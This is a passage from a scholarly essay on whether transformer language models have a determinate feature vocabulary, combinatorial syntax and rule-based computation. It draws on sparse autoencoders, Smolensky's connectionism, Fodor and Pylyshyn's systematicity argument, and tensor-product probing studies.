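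Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) make this relation explicit in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Each general entry in their design has its own small SAE, which runs only when the general entry is active and contributes at most one specific entry. The design represents "corgi" as the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. It follows evidence from Park and others that language models represent categories in this way. One general entry, for marriage, had more specific entries for divorce and engagement.

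The hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 2B better than a flat one with the same number of general entries. In the first-letter test it also showed less absorption, and absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary expanded. Its features were somewhat more consistent across languages. An English sentence and its French translation shared, on average, about 3.8 of their eight most active features, compared with 3.1 for the flat SAE. Some of its features were still hard to interpret, and its reconstructions were far from perfect.

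Of these designs, the hierarchical SAE comes closest to an organized vocabulary, but it does not fully restore a determinate inventory. The researcher still chooses the number of general entries and whether each has 16 or 64 specific ones. The relation between the two levels also varies. One general entry stands for dogs and has a specific entry for corgis, which are a kind of dog. Another stands for the Bay Area and has a specific entry for Stanford, which is a place within it. A third stands for words that sound like "pay" and has a specific entry for the spelling "Pey". A rule that applied what is true of the general term to the specific one would therefore work for dogs but not for the Bay Area.

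The design also guarantees part of the result, because a specific entry cannot be active without its general entry. An optimal flat dictionary, by contrast, cannot contain a pair related in that way. In both cases, whether "dog" and "corgi" can be active together depends largely on how the researchers built the SAE. Better evidence would come from changing what the transformer associates with dogs in general and checking whether its outputs about corgis change too.

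## A new level of description or a change of coordinates

Even a dictionary that depends on its designer's choices could describe a transformer exactly, just as any choice of axes describes a plane exactly. But the description might only be a re-coordinatization, which expresses the same activation vectors in other coordinates without adding a new level. In 1986, Smolensky worked out when a description in terms of patterns has the same laws as the description in terms of units.

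### Patterns as coordinates

Smolensky's chapter, "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", appeared in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), a two-volume work that presented connectionist networks to psychologists as an alternative to their usual models. One can describe a network's state by listing the activity of each unit or the strength of each pattern of activity across the units. If there are as many patterns as units, and no pattern is a weighted sum of the others, the patterns form a basis and either list can be calculated from the other.

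For example, suppose a network has two linear units, whose values change as follows at each step:

u₁′ = 2u₁ + u₂

u₂′ = u₁ + 2u₂

Let the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) stand for two concepts, with strengths a and b. Then u₁ = a + b and u₂ = a − b, and the laws for the patterns are:

a′ = 3a

b′ = b

In both descriptions, each new value is a weighted sum of old values. This works for any linear network. If u is the list of unit values, W the matrix of weights, and P a matrix whose columns are the patterns, then the list of pattern strengths c satisfies u = Pc, and u′ = Wu becomes:

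c′ = P⁻¹WPc

Smolensky (1987) summarized this result in *Connectionist AI, Symbolic AI, and the Brain* by calling the two levels of a linear network isomorphic. The result doesn't depend on what the patterns mean, so two randomly chosen patterns would obey equally exact laws. Finding exact laws for a linear network's concepts would therefore be no evidence that those concepts were a special way to describe the network.

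Some coordinates are still more useful than others. In the example, one can predict a without knowing b, and b without knowing a. If the patterns were instead (1, 0) and (1, 1), with strengths c₁ and c₂, the laws would be c₁′ = c₁ and c₂′ = c₁ + 3c₂. These laws are also exact, but predicting c₂ requires knowing c₁.

### What nonlinearity changes

Linear networks can't compute very much. Smolensky points out that most interesting networks are nonlinear but that nearly all are "quasi-linear", meaning each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to it. To see what this does to the patterns, suppose that a step consists only of applying ReLU to each of the two units. If the network starts with a = 0 and b = 1, its state changes from (1, −1) to (1, 0), which equals:

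½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1)

The pattern (1, 1) was absent before the step and is present after it. The general law for its strength is:

a′ = ½[ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b)]

This law is still exact, but it no longer has the same form as the law for a unit, which applies ReLU to a single sum. It converts the patterns back into units, applies ReLU to each unit, and converts the result back into patterns. Nonlinearity therefore doesn't rule out exact laws for patterns, but it can make them depend on the units again.

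If a is at least as large as the absolute value of b, both units are non-negative, so ReLU changes nothing and the simple laws a′ = a and b′ = b hold exactly. Smolensky gives a more general reason to expect laws for patterns to resemble those for units. A quasi-linear network stores information about a problem in its linear weights, which are usually the only part that learning changes.

The residual stream is linear, so one can rotate it, along with the matrices that use it, without affecting the model. Attention scores, by contrast, multiply one token's query by another token's key. In terms of features, a score is a sum over pairs, with one feature from each token. If each token has 100 active features, there are 10,000 pairs. The formula is exact, but attention then turns the scores for all available tokens into weights that add up to 1, so the effect of any pair also depends on the other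 tokens.

In the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on neurons. Suppose a neuron adds the values of two features, subtracts 1.5 and applies ReLU. Neither feature has an effect when it is active alone at a value of 1, but when both have that value, the neuron's activity is 0.5. A list of each feature's separate effects would not include this joint effect. The neurons have the same special status as the units in Smolensky's analysis, and rotating the residual stream doesn't remove it.

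### More directions than dimensions

The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* uses the term "overcomplete linear basis" for a set with more directions than the space has dimensions, but such a set isn't a basis in the ordinary sense.

The three directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, DNA and Arabic script, which are 120 degrees apart in a plane, add up to zero. The codes (1, 0, 0) and (1 + t, t, t) therefore give the same vector for every positive t:

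(1 + t)d₁ + t d₂ + t d₃ = d₁ + t(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) = d₁

The sparsity rule, not the vector, determines whether only the bridge feature is active or all three are. The total activation is 1 + 3t, so a penalty on it selects t = 0. A rule that allowed negative values and minimized the sum of their squares would select (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), making all three features active on the same vector. Templeton and colleagues relate superposition to the mathematics of frames, which are sets of vectors that may contain more members than a basis needs. The second rule is the standard way to choose coefficients in frame theory.

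Later layers can't respond to t because they receive only the vector. Still, once the rule is fixed, each vector has a definite code, and a short code may reflect something real about how the transformer produced the vector. A rotated basis can describe every possible vector exactly, but a dictionary can use few active entries to describe a collection of vectors only if those vectors have a suitable structure.

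An overcomplete code also makes it harder to treat features as separate variables. Suppose the bridge and DNA features are both active at 1, and someone adds the Arabic direction to raise that feature from 0 to 1. The three directions cancel, leaving the zero vector, whose sparsest code is (0, 0, 0), so the intervention switches off the bridge and DNA features and leaves the Arabic feature at 0. Such complete cancellations should be rare in a high-dimensional space with few active features, but researchers need to check that their interventions leave the other features roughly unchanged.

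### What makes a description a level

In 1982, the cognitive scientist David Marr proposed studying information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level its representations and procedures, and the implementation level its physical parts. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* applies this scheme to language models. We know that they are trained to predict the next token and that their hardware multiplies matrices, but we know much less about the algorithm. Kelly compares calling a language model a pattern matcher to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain the shape of the river system.

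A dictionary could supply the representations at Marr's algorithmic level, but not the procedures. Kelly argues similarly that a complete catalogue of circuits, the small sets of model components that together produce a particular behaviour, would not be a theory of the model, just as a parts list is not a theory of an engine. Kelly wants a "middle-level theory" that explains the system as a whole, and compares developing one to the work of Sadi Carnot, who worked out what a theory of heat engines had to explain before statistical mechanics existed.

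A level of description can be useful without meeting this standard. A small set of features could explain how a model answers questions about countries even if nobody understood the rest of the model. Kelly proposes classifying language models as systems of "representational compression", which preserve recurring statistical structure from their training text. This describes what the models do with the text, but a theory of their processing would also have to specify how one internal state leads to the next.

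Allen Newell's 1982 article "The Knowledge Level" gives a more detailed account of levels. In a computer, each level has its own components, ways of combining them and laws of behaviour, and one can describe it without referring to the levels below. A program's variables and expressions meet this standard, but Smolensky thought that conceptual descriptions of networks did not. In his circuit network, groups of units act much like rules. In other networks, activity spreads from pattern to pattern. In the network with forty features of rooms, a typical bathroom corresponds to a peak in how well the active features fit together, and removing the bathtub lowers the fit. Each description captures real regularities, but their forms differ so much that he concluded the symbolic level lacks "formal unity".

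Dictionary features could provide more unity because they are all the same kind of component, but they would still need laws of their own. A law such as "a feature for a country, together with a request for its capital, leads to the feature for that capital" is more general than a list of what happened to each activation vector, because it covers many vectors and remains true if the whole space is rotated.

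In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett counts a pattern as real if the data can be compressed, meaning that some description of the data is shorter than a list of every detail, even if that description contains mistakes. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. A group of five cells called a glider reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Anyone who knows this can predict that the glider will be 100 cells further along after 400 steps, without calculating what any cell does, as long as it doesn't hit anything.

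Comparing an SAE's output with the raw activation vector can overstate how much the SAE compresses. Suppose an activation vector has 4,096 numbers, and an SAE with a million entries rebuilds it from 100 of them, leaving 20% of the variance unexplained. Specifying which entries are active takes about 1,470 bits, and storing each strength with 8 bits adds 800, for a total of about 2,270. Storing the original vector with 8 bits per number takes 32,768 bits, about fourteen times as many, but is much more accurate. If the numbers were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a code that also left 20% of the variance unexplained could use as few as 4,800 bits. The SAE would then save about half, not 93%. Real activations are more regular than that, so an ordinary code might need even fewer bits. The dictionary itself also contains about 4 billion numbers, although it is stored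 only once for all the text it describes.

A new level of description must help predict later states as well as compress individual ones. The glider is useful because its position and direction are enough to predict where it will be later. Features should likewise predict later features without the details they leave out. Researchers could test this by finding inputs with nearly the same active features and swapping their reconstruction errors. If the later features and the output stayed the same, the discarded details would be irrelevant to them. A more demanding test would also round the feature values to a few levels. Rounding should not change how classical symbols are processed, because that depends on which tokens are present.

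A description could pass these tests and still track variables that have no effect of their own. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and others began applying to neural networks in 2021, addresses this problem. It requires a mapping from a network's states to the variables of a simpler model, such that interventions on the network have the effects the simpler model predicts.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it starts by adding the first two and storing their sum, S. On the input (1, 2, 3), S should be 3, and the answer is 6. On the input (4, 5, 6), S should be 9, and the answer is 15. In an interchange intervention, researchers copy the part of the network's state that supposedly stores S from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the first run's answer should change to 9 + 3 = 12. If that part stored the final sum instead, the answer would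 change to 15. Getting the predicted answer for many pairs of inputs is good evidence that the network uses S.

The result depends on which mappings researchers allow. A sufficiently complicated mapping could do much of the calculation itself, and the supposed variables would then reflect the mapping more than the network. Linear mappings reduce this risk but don't guarantee a new level. In the two-unit network, every choice of basis passes the test, because one can change any pattern's strength and calculate the effect exactly. Causal abstraction is strong evidence for a level only when the simpler model also leaves out most of the details, as the model with S does.

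### The strong feature hypothesis

According to the strong feature hypothesis, a transformer represents every variable in its computation along its own direction, and each direction has one meaning that people can understand. If so, a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the computation completely. Good evidence supports the weaker hypothesis that transformers represent many properties linearly, but it doesn't follow that everything in the model has this form.

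Some objections to the strong version come from within SAE research. One is that a variable can have a clear role without standing for anything in the text. For example, a program that repeats an operation ten times may use a counter. A transformer could store a similar variable along a direction, but an analyst who looked only at the text that activated that direction might never work out what it did. The linear representation hypothesis could therefore be true of every variable even if many had no conceptual meaning.

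The same direction can also have different roles in different computations. In small language models, some features help match a verb to a singular or plural noun, although the examples that activate them most strongly suggest something much more specific. A label based on those examples would misdescribe what they do in this task. Even a good label may not answer the main question of how the model computes the feature. A feature for Arabic script shows that the model has recognized Arabic, but not whether it used only the letters or also grammar.

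The most far-reaching objection is that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. A chess player who always moves knights legally need not look up a stored rule. If all knowledge consisted of stored rules, the player would need a second rule for applying the first, a third for applying the second, and so on without end, so some correct behavior must come from how the system is built. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because it searched through many continuations, without storing a reason for the choice that one could read off as a feature.

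The best reply is that these examples mostly concern knowledge in the weights or in the process as a whole, while a dictionary describes states. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that classical machines can follow rules they don't represent, so a transformer with no feature for the rule that governs knight moves could still apply that rule to its features for knights and squares. AlphaZero's search program also stores explicit values for the moves it considers, even if no variable contains the reason for its final choice. In a transformer, any intermediate result that a later layer uses on the same token has to be in the activation vector. If the later layer responds to that result along a single direction, the result is a feature in the relevant sense, however the model calculated it.

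This reply defends the idea that some of a transformer's states are made of explicit variables, but a catalogue of features would still be an incomplete description because it would leave out the knowledge in the weights. The reply also doesn't guarantee that the variables have conceptual meanings. One could label the counter "number of repetitions so far", but that concept comes from the study of algorithms, and a person wouldn't use it to continue the sentence. The objections therefore support Smolensky's position even if most of the variables are explicit. They also count against safety plans that rely on checking every feature in a list for danger, since this would be sufficient only if the list couldn't leave out anything dangerous.

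### Realism, instrumentalism and pluralism

A realist about features holds that a transformer has a particular set of features, whether or not anyone finds them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) takes this view when it describes features as fundamental units of a network's computation, though it adds that how many features models use is poorly understood. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* suggests a way to make the view precise. A network with superposition might be a compressed version of a larger, sparser network in which every neuron stands for one concept, and the smaller network's features would then be the larger network's neurons.

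If this is right, the large network would use a local code. In Smolensky's own networks, patterns have the meanings but the laws govern units, and he observed that local networks lack this gap. A transformer that exactly simulated a large local network would therefore be a serious counterexample to his account of distributed networks. However, a local network need not be a classical symbol system, as the "A&B" node showed.

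The large network is hypothetical, however. Training adjusted the small one directly, and more than one large network could correspond to it. One might have a neuron for dogs and another for whatever distinguishes corgis, while a second might have a separate neuron for each breed. When SAEs produce several equally good dictionaries, a realist has to say that at most one is correct, or that each contains only part of the real set. Reconstruction quality can't determine which, so the realist needs evidence about how the transformer uses the directions.

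An instrumentalist regards features as tools for prediction and control. On this view, it is not puzzling that several dictionaries work equally well, and researchers can choose whichever suits the task. Smolensky took a similar view of some conceptual descriptions. He wrote that a network can behave as though it had a stored description of bathrooms even though none is "really there" at the fundamental level, and that such descriptions may be useful without being a basis for precise models. But instrumentalism does not explain why the tools work. If changing one direction reliably changes a model's answers in many contexts, the obvious explanation is that the model uses something close to that direction.

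A pluralist accepts that explanation but doesn't expect it to single out one dictionary. Dennett allows that two people may find different real patterns in the same data, with one accepting more errors in return for a simpler description. Similarly, a dictionary with a feature for dogs and another with features for breeds could both capture something the transformer uses. A pluralist can still reject some dictionaries, because if two of them predict different results for the same intervention, at least one is wrong.

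It is harder to choose between two descriptions when both make the right predictions. Take again the vector (6, 0), which one dictionary describes as 6 × (1, 0) and another as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.6, −0.8), and suppose that a later neuron is active only if the first number exceeds 5. The first dictionary gives the law that the neuron is active if the feature's value exceeds 5, and the second gives the law that it is active if 0.6 times the sum of the two features' values exceeds 5. Removing one of the second dictionary's two features lowers the first number to 3, so the second law correctly predicts that the neuron will switch off, and the laws agree in every such case.

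An instrumentalist would use whichever dictionary was more convenient, and a pluralist could accept both while noting that the first is simpler. A realist has a better reason to prefer the first, because the neuron responds to the direction (1, 0). This kind of evidence could justify realism about some features even when SAEs learn different dictionaries. But a transformer has many neurons and attention heads that read from the same residual stream. If another neuron responded to (0.6, 0.8), the second dictionary would contain its direction and the first would not. There could then be a fact about which features each component uses, but no single inventory for the whole transformer.

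## Whether features have combinatorial syntax

A symbol system needs a syntax as well as a vocabulary. Even if every component of a transformer used the same set of features as its vocabulary, the model might still lack a syntax. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionist representations lack one.

### Constituents and systematicity

Anyone who writes P&Q on the machine's tape also writes P on it. Fodor and Pylyshyn take this to be the mark of a genuine constituent: it is physically present whenever the whole is. In philosophers' terms, tokening the whole also tokens the part. (A token here is an instance of a symbol, not a piece of a language model's input.)

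They insist on this because of systematicity, the fact that mental abilities come in related groups. People who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. A traveller with a phrase book could memorize just one of these sentences, but any fluent speaker of English understands both. The classical explanation is that the two thoughts have the same constituents and the same form, so a mind that can build one can also build the other.

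A network with a separate node for each thought could have a node for one thought but lack the node for a related one. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that connectionist theory permits this network as well as one with both nodes, so it does not explain why people can always think both thoughts.

### The dispute over tensor products

Smolensky replied in part with the coffee example, in which the vector for coffee varies with its container. Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected it in "Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity" (1990), arguing that parts that change with their context can't explain systematicity. If the "Paul" in "Jerry loves Paul" is a different item from the "Paul" in "Paul loves Jerry", having the first thought doesn't give someone the parts needed for the second.

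Tensor products avoid this problem because "Paul" has a single filler vector, which the code multiplies by the role vector for either subject or object. Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the network contains only the final sum, and no group of its units has the values of the vector for "Paul". One can calculate the parts from the sum, but a part that isn't tokened can't cause anything, so they thought it would take a miracle for the network's behaviour to depend on it.

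The philosopher Tim van Gelder described the disagreement differently in "Compositionality: A Connectionist Variation on a Classical Theme", also from 1990. In concatenative compositionality, the whole contains tokens of its parts. Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for recovering the parts again. One of his examples is Gödel numbering, which encodes an expression as a product of prime numbers. Let cats be 1 and dogs be 2, and let the subject be the power of 2 and the object the power of 3:

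cats chase dogs: 2¹ × 3² = 18

dogs chase cats: 2² × 3¹ = 12

Factoring 18 recovers both nouns and their positions, although the numeral "18" contains no symbol for either animal. Van Gelder argued that networks could process codes of this kind without first extracting the parts.

### Recovering and ablating a part

An SAE recovers features from a vector that contains only their sum, so it provides functional compositionality at best. Recovery alone does not answer Fodor and McLaughlin's objection, since a person can factor 18 even if the machine that stores it only looks the number up in a table and never uses its factors. Ablation is more relevant because it measures how the output changes when a feature is removed from the activation vector.

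The earlier tensor product example shows how a part can have an effect without being in any particular place. The matrix for "cats chase dogs" has the first row (1, 0), and the matrix for "dogs chase cats" has the first row (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a later neuron gives the two numbers in this row weights of 1 and −0.75, and ignores the second row:

cats chase dogs: 1 × 1 + (−0.75) × 0 = 1

dogs chase cats: 1 × 0.6 + (−0.75) × 0.8 = 0

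The neuron is active when cats are the subject but not when they are the object, and subtracting the product of "cats" and "subject" from the first matrix switches it off. The subtracted part is a definite amount along one direction, and the neuron's weights measure that amount. The part is therefore a cause, if a cause is something that makes a difference to what happens next.

Ablation can therefore show that such parts have an effect, but it does not establish a syntax. The neuron would behave the same way if "cats-as-subject" were an atomic feature that did not contain "cats". Showing syntax requires separating the filler from the role, for example by moving the same filler to a new role or predicting a new combination from its parts.

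### Lists without order

An SAE's list of active features has no order, so the features for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" form the same list whether cats chase dogs or dogs chase cats. A model could mark the subject by activating its feature at a strength of 1 and the object's at 0.5, but a feature's strength would then no longer measure how strongly its concept is present.

The missing information could be in the features themselves if they are marked for role, like "cats-as-subject". Otherwise, it has to be outside the list, perhaps in how the model connects the vectors of different tokens, in the geometry of the dictionary's directions, or in whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

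Features may not combine reliably even when word order is not at issue. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added up to five compatible adjectives to sentences like "This is a shovel", as in "This is a yellow shovel", and compared the features active on the noun. Typically, 20–60% of the features active in the short sentence were inactive in the longer one, whereas if features combined like items in a bag, "shovel" would keep its features and gain some for "yellow". The loss grew with the number of adjectives and was often greater in later layers.

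SAEs do not always behave this way. In a test with artificial vectors built from 70 known features, when the team combined two vectors, wide enough dictionaries kept the features of each. A TopK autoencoder can't do this in general, because it must switch off one feature for each new one it activates. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that the usual explanations fully account for the losses. Overlap between directions seems too weak to cause so much loss, and Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed similar losses.

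Some of the lost features may have had nothing to do with shovels. For instance, a feature for nouns that directly follow "a" should switch off when "yellow" comes between them. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself, so the model may already have used their information. The lost features also had slightly lower labelling scores than those that remained. The experiment therefore does not show that adding "yellow" weakens the model's representation of the shovel.

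It does show that the complete list for a noun is not a constituent of the list for a longer phrase. On the tape, P is the same token whether or not "&Q" follows it. The lists are more like Smolensky's coffee vectors, which change with their context. However, a stable core for "shovel" may remain among the features that stay active.

Comparing whole lists of active features does not capture human concepts any better. Bolik and colleagues grouped words into categories, such as birds and furniture, by how many active features they shared. In most settings, the best of these groupings matched human categories less well than the best grouping based on the raw vectors. The overlaps were also almost unrelated to how typical people judge a member to be of its category. For example, people judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin.

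### Binding between tokens

Much of a transformer's binding takes place between tokens rather than within a single vector. To answer "Who loves pie?" after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to connect "pie" to "Ann". Earlier studies found that models gather information about a group of words at the group's last token, and later use attention to retrieve one word given another.

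Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined how nine language models carry out this retrieval. In one of their examples, the model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. In a second run, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The team copied the final token's vector from the second run into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. The new answer depends on what that vector specifies:

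| Mechanism | What the copied vector specifies | Answer in the first run |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | Jam |
| Lexical | The clause about Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pie |

The reflexive mechanism makes sense because tokens receive information only from earlier tokens. When the question is "Who loves tea?", the token "Tim" cannot contain information about "tea", which came after it, so the model can't find "Tim" by looking for a token that mentions tea. The mechanism still seems roundabout, since the model must already have found a pointer to the answer.

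Previous studies, which mostly used short lists, had emphasized the positional mechanism. In lists of 20 clauses, it controlled the answer only near the beginning and end. In the middle it accounted for about 20% of answers, and the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a model that agreed 95% with the language models' next-token probabilities.

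None of these mechanisms needs a feature for "pie, as loved by Ann". Instead, the two are connected by pointers that attention uses to find the right token. A list of each token's features could include such a pointer without showing what it points to. The binding happens outside the dictionary, and it works for pairs that the model has probably never seen. But it depends on position, unlike the tape machine, which treats P the same way wherever P&Q occurs.

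### Replacing a network's vectors with tensor products

Binding between tokens does not explain how a single vector can represent a whole sentence. McCoy, Soulos, Linzen and Smolensky used a method called DISCOVER (dissecting compositionality in vector representations) to test whether such vectors have the structure of a tensor product.

The researchers first decide which fillers and roles each input contains. They then train the same kind of encoder that Zhang and McCoy used to approximate the network's own vector with a linearly transformed tensor product. Finally, they replace the original vector with the encoder's and run the rest of the network. They score the encoder by the share of new inputs for which the network still gives the entire correct output.

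The choice of roles, or role scheme, is a hypothesis about how the network represents position. For networks that process lists of letters, the team compared five schemes:

| Role scheme | Role of Q in QMZC | Role of M in QMZC |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | First | Second |
| Right-to-left | Fourth from last | Third from last |
| Bidirectional | No letters before, three after | One letter before, two after |
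| Neighbours | Between the start and M | Between Q and Z |
| Bag of words | Present | Present |

The networks copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters, and their designs included transformers. Bidirectional roles gave an average score above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and design, and 97.3% in the other. The bag-of-words scheme, which leaves out all structure, always did badly.

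The method can fail even with a sensible hypothesis. Left-to-right roles gave a poor match for recurrent networks that reversed lists, while right-to-left roles were nearly as good as bidirectional ones. Using more roles doesn't guarantee success. The bidirectional scheme has only 21 roles but always did better than the neighbour scheme, which has 729.

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models, including Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained separate decoders to reconstruct a sentence or list from a model's vector for the final full stop. For simple sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, the decoders made no errors when given the tensor product version of the vector instead. For more complex sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar, even when the decoders were trained to produce grammatical analyses. The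 full-stop vectors therefore have a structure, but it seems to reflect mainly word order.

These decoders were new networks, so the results do not show that the language models themselves use the structure. The team therefore replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for nearly the whole variable part of the prompt, at all 25 layers, and let the model produce the answer. The tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting English sentences.

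The best scheme assumed that each token's vector represents that token and all earlier ones, with roles specific to the task. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "poet" would also represent "spy", and its role would specify both words' positions in the sentence. With these roles, GPT-OSS's accuracy was within 2.36 percentage points of normal on every task. Schemes in which each vector represented only its own token did worse.

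### Moving and replacing parts

If these vectors consist of filler-role pairs, it should be possible to edit one pair without changing the others. To change QMZ to QMU, for example, one subtracts the vector for Z in third position and adds the vector for U in that position.

GPT-OSS gave the answer expected for the edited input 90.3% of the time on average, across 31 types of edit with 100 trials of each. Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 changed the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded in 97.8% of trials. In the Python task, editing the vectors so that the program called a different function worked 95% of the time.

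In other edits, the team kept the filler and changed its role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they could move "polite" to the economists, and GPT-OSS would convert the sentence to the present tense as if the economists were the polite ones. This worked for 98% of adjectives, 95.8% of relative clauses and 89.2% of prepositional phrases. Moving a relative clause can also require changing its verb from singular to plural, so the model has to connect the clause to its new noun. In a separate test, edits that followed the sentence's structure worked well, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed.

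Replacing a filler worked almost as well when the team edited only the affected token's vectors. Changing a role this way worked much less well, which suggests that information about structure is spread over the tokens that follow. A dictionary applied to one token at a time could identify the word "polite" and still miss much of what determines which noun it describes.

These results are a much better answer to Fodor and McLaughlin than ablating a single feature. The researchers used an equation to calculate a part's effect, changed only that part, and usually got the behaviour that the new structure required. But an atomic feature for each pair would also explain these results.

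### Predicting combinations the encoder has not seen

To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some filler-role pairs while training the encoder. The network's training data did include these pairs, so the test measures how the network represents them, not whether it can handle new ones.

Suppose the encoder was trained on "cats", "dogs" and "horses" as subjects, but only "cats" and "dogs" as objects, and that the vector for "horses" lies halfway between those for "cats" and "dogs". If the network binds the same noun vectors to both roles, "horses" as an object must lie halfway between "cats" and "dogs" as objects, so the encoder can predict it. If each noun-role pair has its own arbitrary direction, "horses" as an object could lie anywhere.

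An encoder might still get some answers right by elimination. In the list AMCDQW, suppose the pairs for A, C and D are new to it. It could still place M, Q and W, then put the remaining letters into the three gaps at random, which gives the right order one time in 3! = 6. In general, the chance is 1/n! for n withheld pairs, or about 4% for four.

When the researchers withheld several pairs at once, the encoders clearly beat this baseline for every type of letter network except transformers trained to interleave lists. They also clearly beat it for the full stops in all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. In networks the researchers built with a known code, the encoder generalized if the code used systematic binding and failed otherwise.

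The arithmetic result could mean that GPT-OSS represents a number in each position separately. But noise could also explain the failure to beat the baseline, and the arithmetic encoder had only about 10,700 training examples, compared with 200,000 for each of the other tasks. Edits to numbers worked almost perfectly, which confirms that successful edits alone can't distinguish binding from atomic pairs.

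The test is compatible with dictionary features such as "cats-as-subject", which can themselves be built from tensor products. It shows that the directions for such features would not be arbitrary, because the step from "cats-as-subject" to "cats-as-object" would follow a pattern that also applies to other nouns. The syntax would be in the relations between dictionary entries, so a researcher who treated the entries as a list of labels would miss it.

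### Tensor product probes

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) looks for such relations in OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello. The model receives only lists of moves, but linear probes can determine from its activations whether each of the 64 squares is empty, holds the current player's piece, or holds the opponent's. This takes 192 directions, one for each combination of square and state.

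Their probe instead learns one vector for each square and one for each of the three states. It maps the activation vector to a matrix B and calculates a score for each combination:

score = r · Bf

The vector r represents the square and f represents its state. This probe was 99% accurate with about 57,000 parameters, while the linear probes needed about 98,000. Compressing the linear probes to the same size with a standard method that ignores squares and states lowered their accuracy to 85%. Changing a square's state in the matrix and mapping the change back into the model produced almost exactly the right set of legal moves, though edits with the linear probes worked about as well.

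A control experiment weakens this evidence for syntax. The team assigned a random vector to each combination of square and state, then represented each board as the sum of its 64 vectors. This code is atomic, but a tensor product probe trained on it was also 99% accurate. Accurate decoding therefore does not show that the model binds squares to states.

The OthelloGPT probe's vectors for squares reflect the layout of the board more than the random code's do. About 60% of the squares whose vectors were closest to a given square's vector were its neighbours on the board. Distances in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between squares, compared with 24% for the random code. This relationship between the model's directions for different squares does not establish that squares and states are separate constituents. Lee and colleagues do not claim that it does, and describe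 their result as a factorization of the linear directions. Withholding some combinations of square and state would be a better test.

### Compositional codes and systematic behaviour

Both methods depend on researchers to supply the structure. An SAE can find directions that researchers did not specify in advance, but it does not sort them into fillers and roles. DISCOVER tests whether fillers and roles chosen by researchers fit the network's vectors. It can also succeed with roles that are more detailed than the network's own, because the encoder can ignore the extra distinctions. A good fit therefore shows that the vectors have some structure of this general kind, but it does not establish the network's exact roles.

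The tasks were also well suited to symbols, since a short program could solve each one perfectly, whereas no known program can continue an ordinary conversation by rules alone. The results are therefore strong evidence of constituents in arithmetic expressions, lists and simple sentences, but it remains open whether vectors for ordinary text are also built from constituents.

Even where the code is compositional, it may not explain systematicity. Kim and Linzen showed in 2020 that networks trained to translate sentences into representations of their meaning often failed when a familiar word appeared in a new grammatical role. A network that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when the word appeared as an object. The networks were much smaller than current language models, but McCoy and colleagues cite similar failures in many other studies.

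They suggest that a network may learn compositional vectors only for combinations it has encountered. They compare this to a table that stores one vector per word. Training can arrange the table so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". But if "queen" never occurs in training, nothing moves its vector to the right place, even though the rest of the table is compositional.

This resembles Fodor and McLaughlin's original objection. A classical machine that can represent "cats" as a subject and "dogs" as an object can also represent them with the roles reversed, because it builds both sentences from the same tokens. A transformer may learn a code with the same property, and DISCOVER is good evidence that some do. But the property depends on training rather than on the architecture, so a transformer with constituents in its vectors could still process "cats chase dogs" correctly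 but not "dogs chase cats".

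## Whether transformers compute over features by rules

A transformer could build its vectors from reusable constituents and still process them without general rules. It could have many separate links, such as one from "it is raining and the bridge is open" to "it is raining", instead of the tape machine's single operation for every P&Q. It would fail only on expressions for which it had no link.

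The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes content-specific from non-content-specific computation in "Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks" (2023). A step is content-specific if it is right only because of what its particular representations stand for. Moving from "Dallas" to "Texas" is right because Dallas is in Texas, and moving from "Denver" to "Texas" would be a mistake. A non-content-specific step, such as inferring P from P&Q, is right whatever P and Q stand for. Shea argues that training gives a basic deep network a large set of content-specific dispositions, and that some networks with an added memory combine both kinds of computation.

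A small example shows the difference in terms of vectors. Suppose a network stores state capitals in a matrix:

M = Austin × Texasᵀ + Sacramento × Californiaᵀ + …

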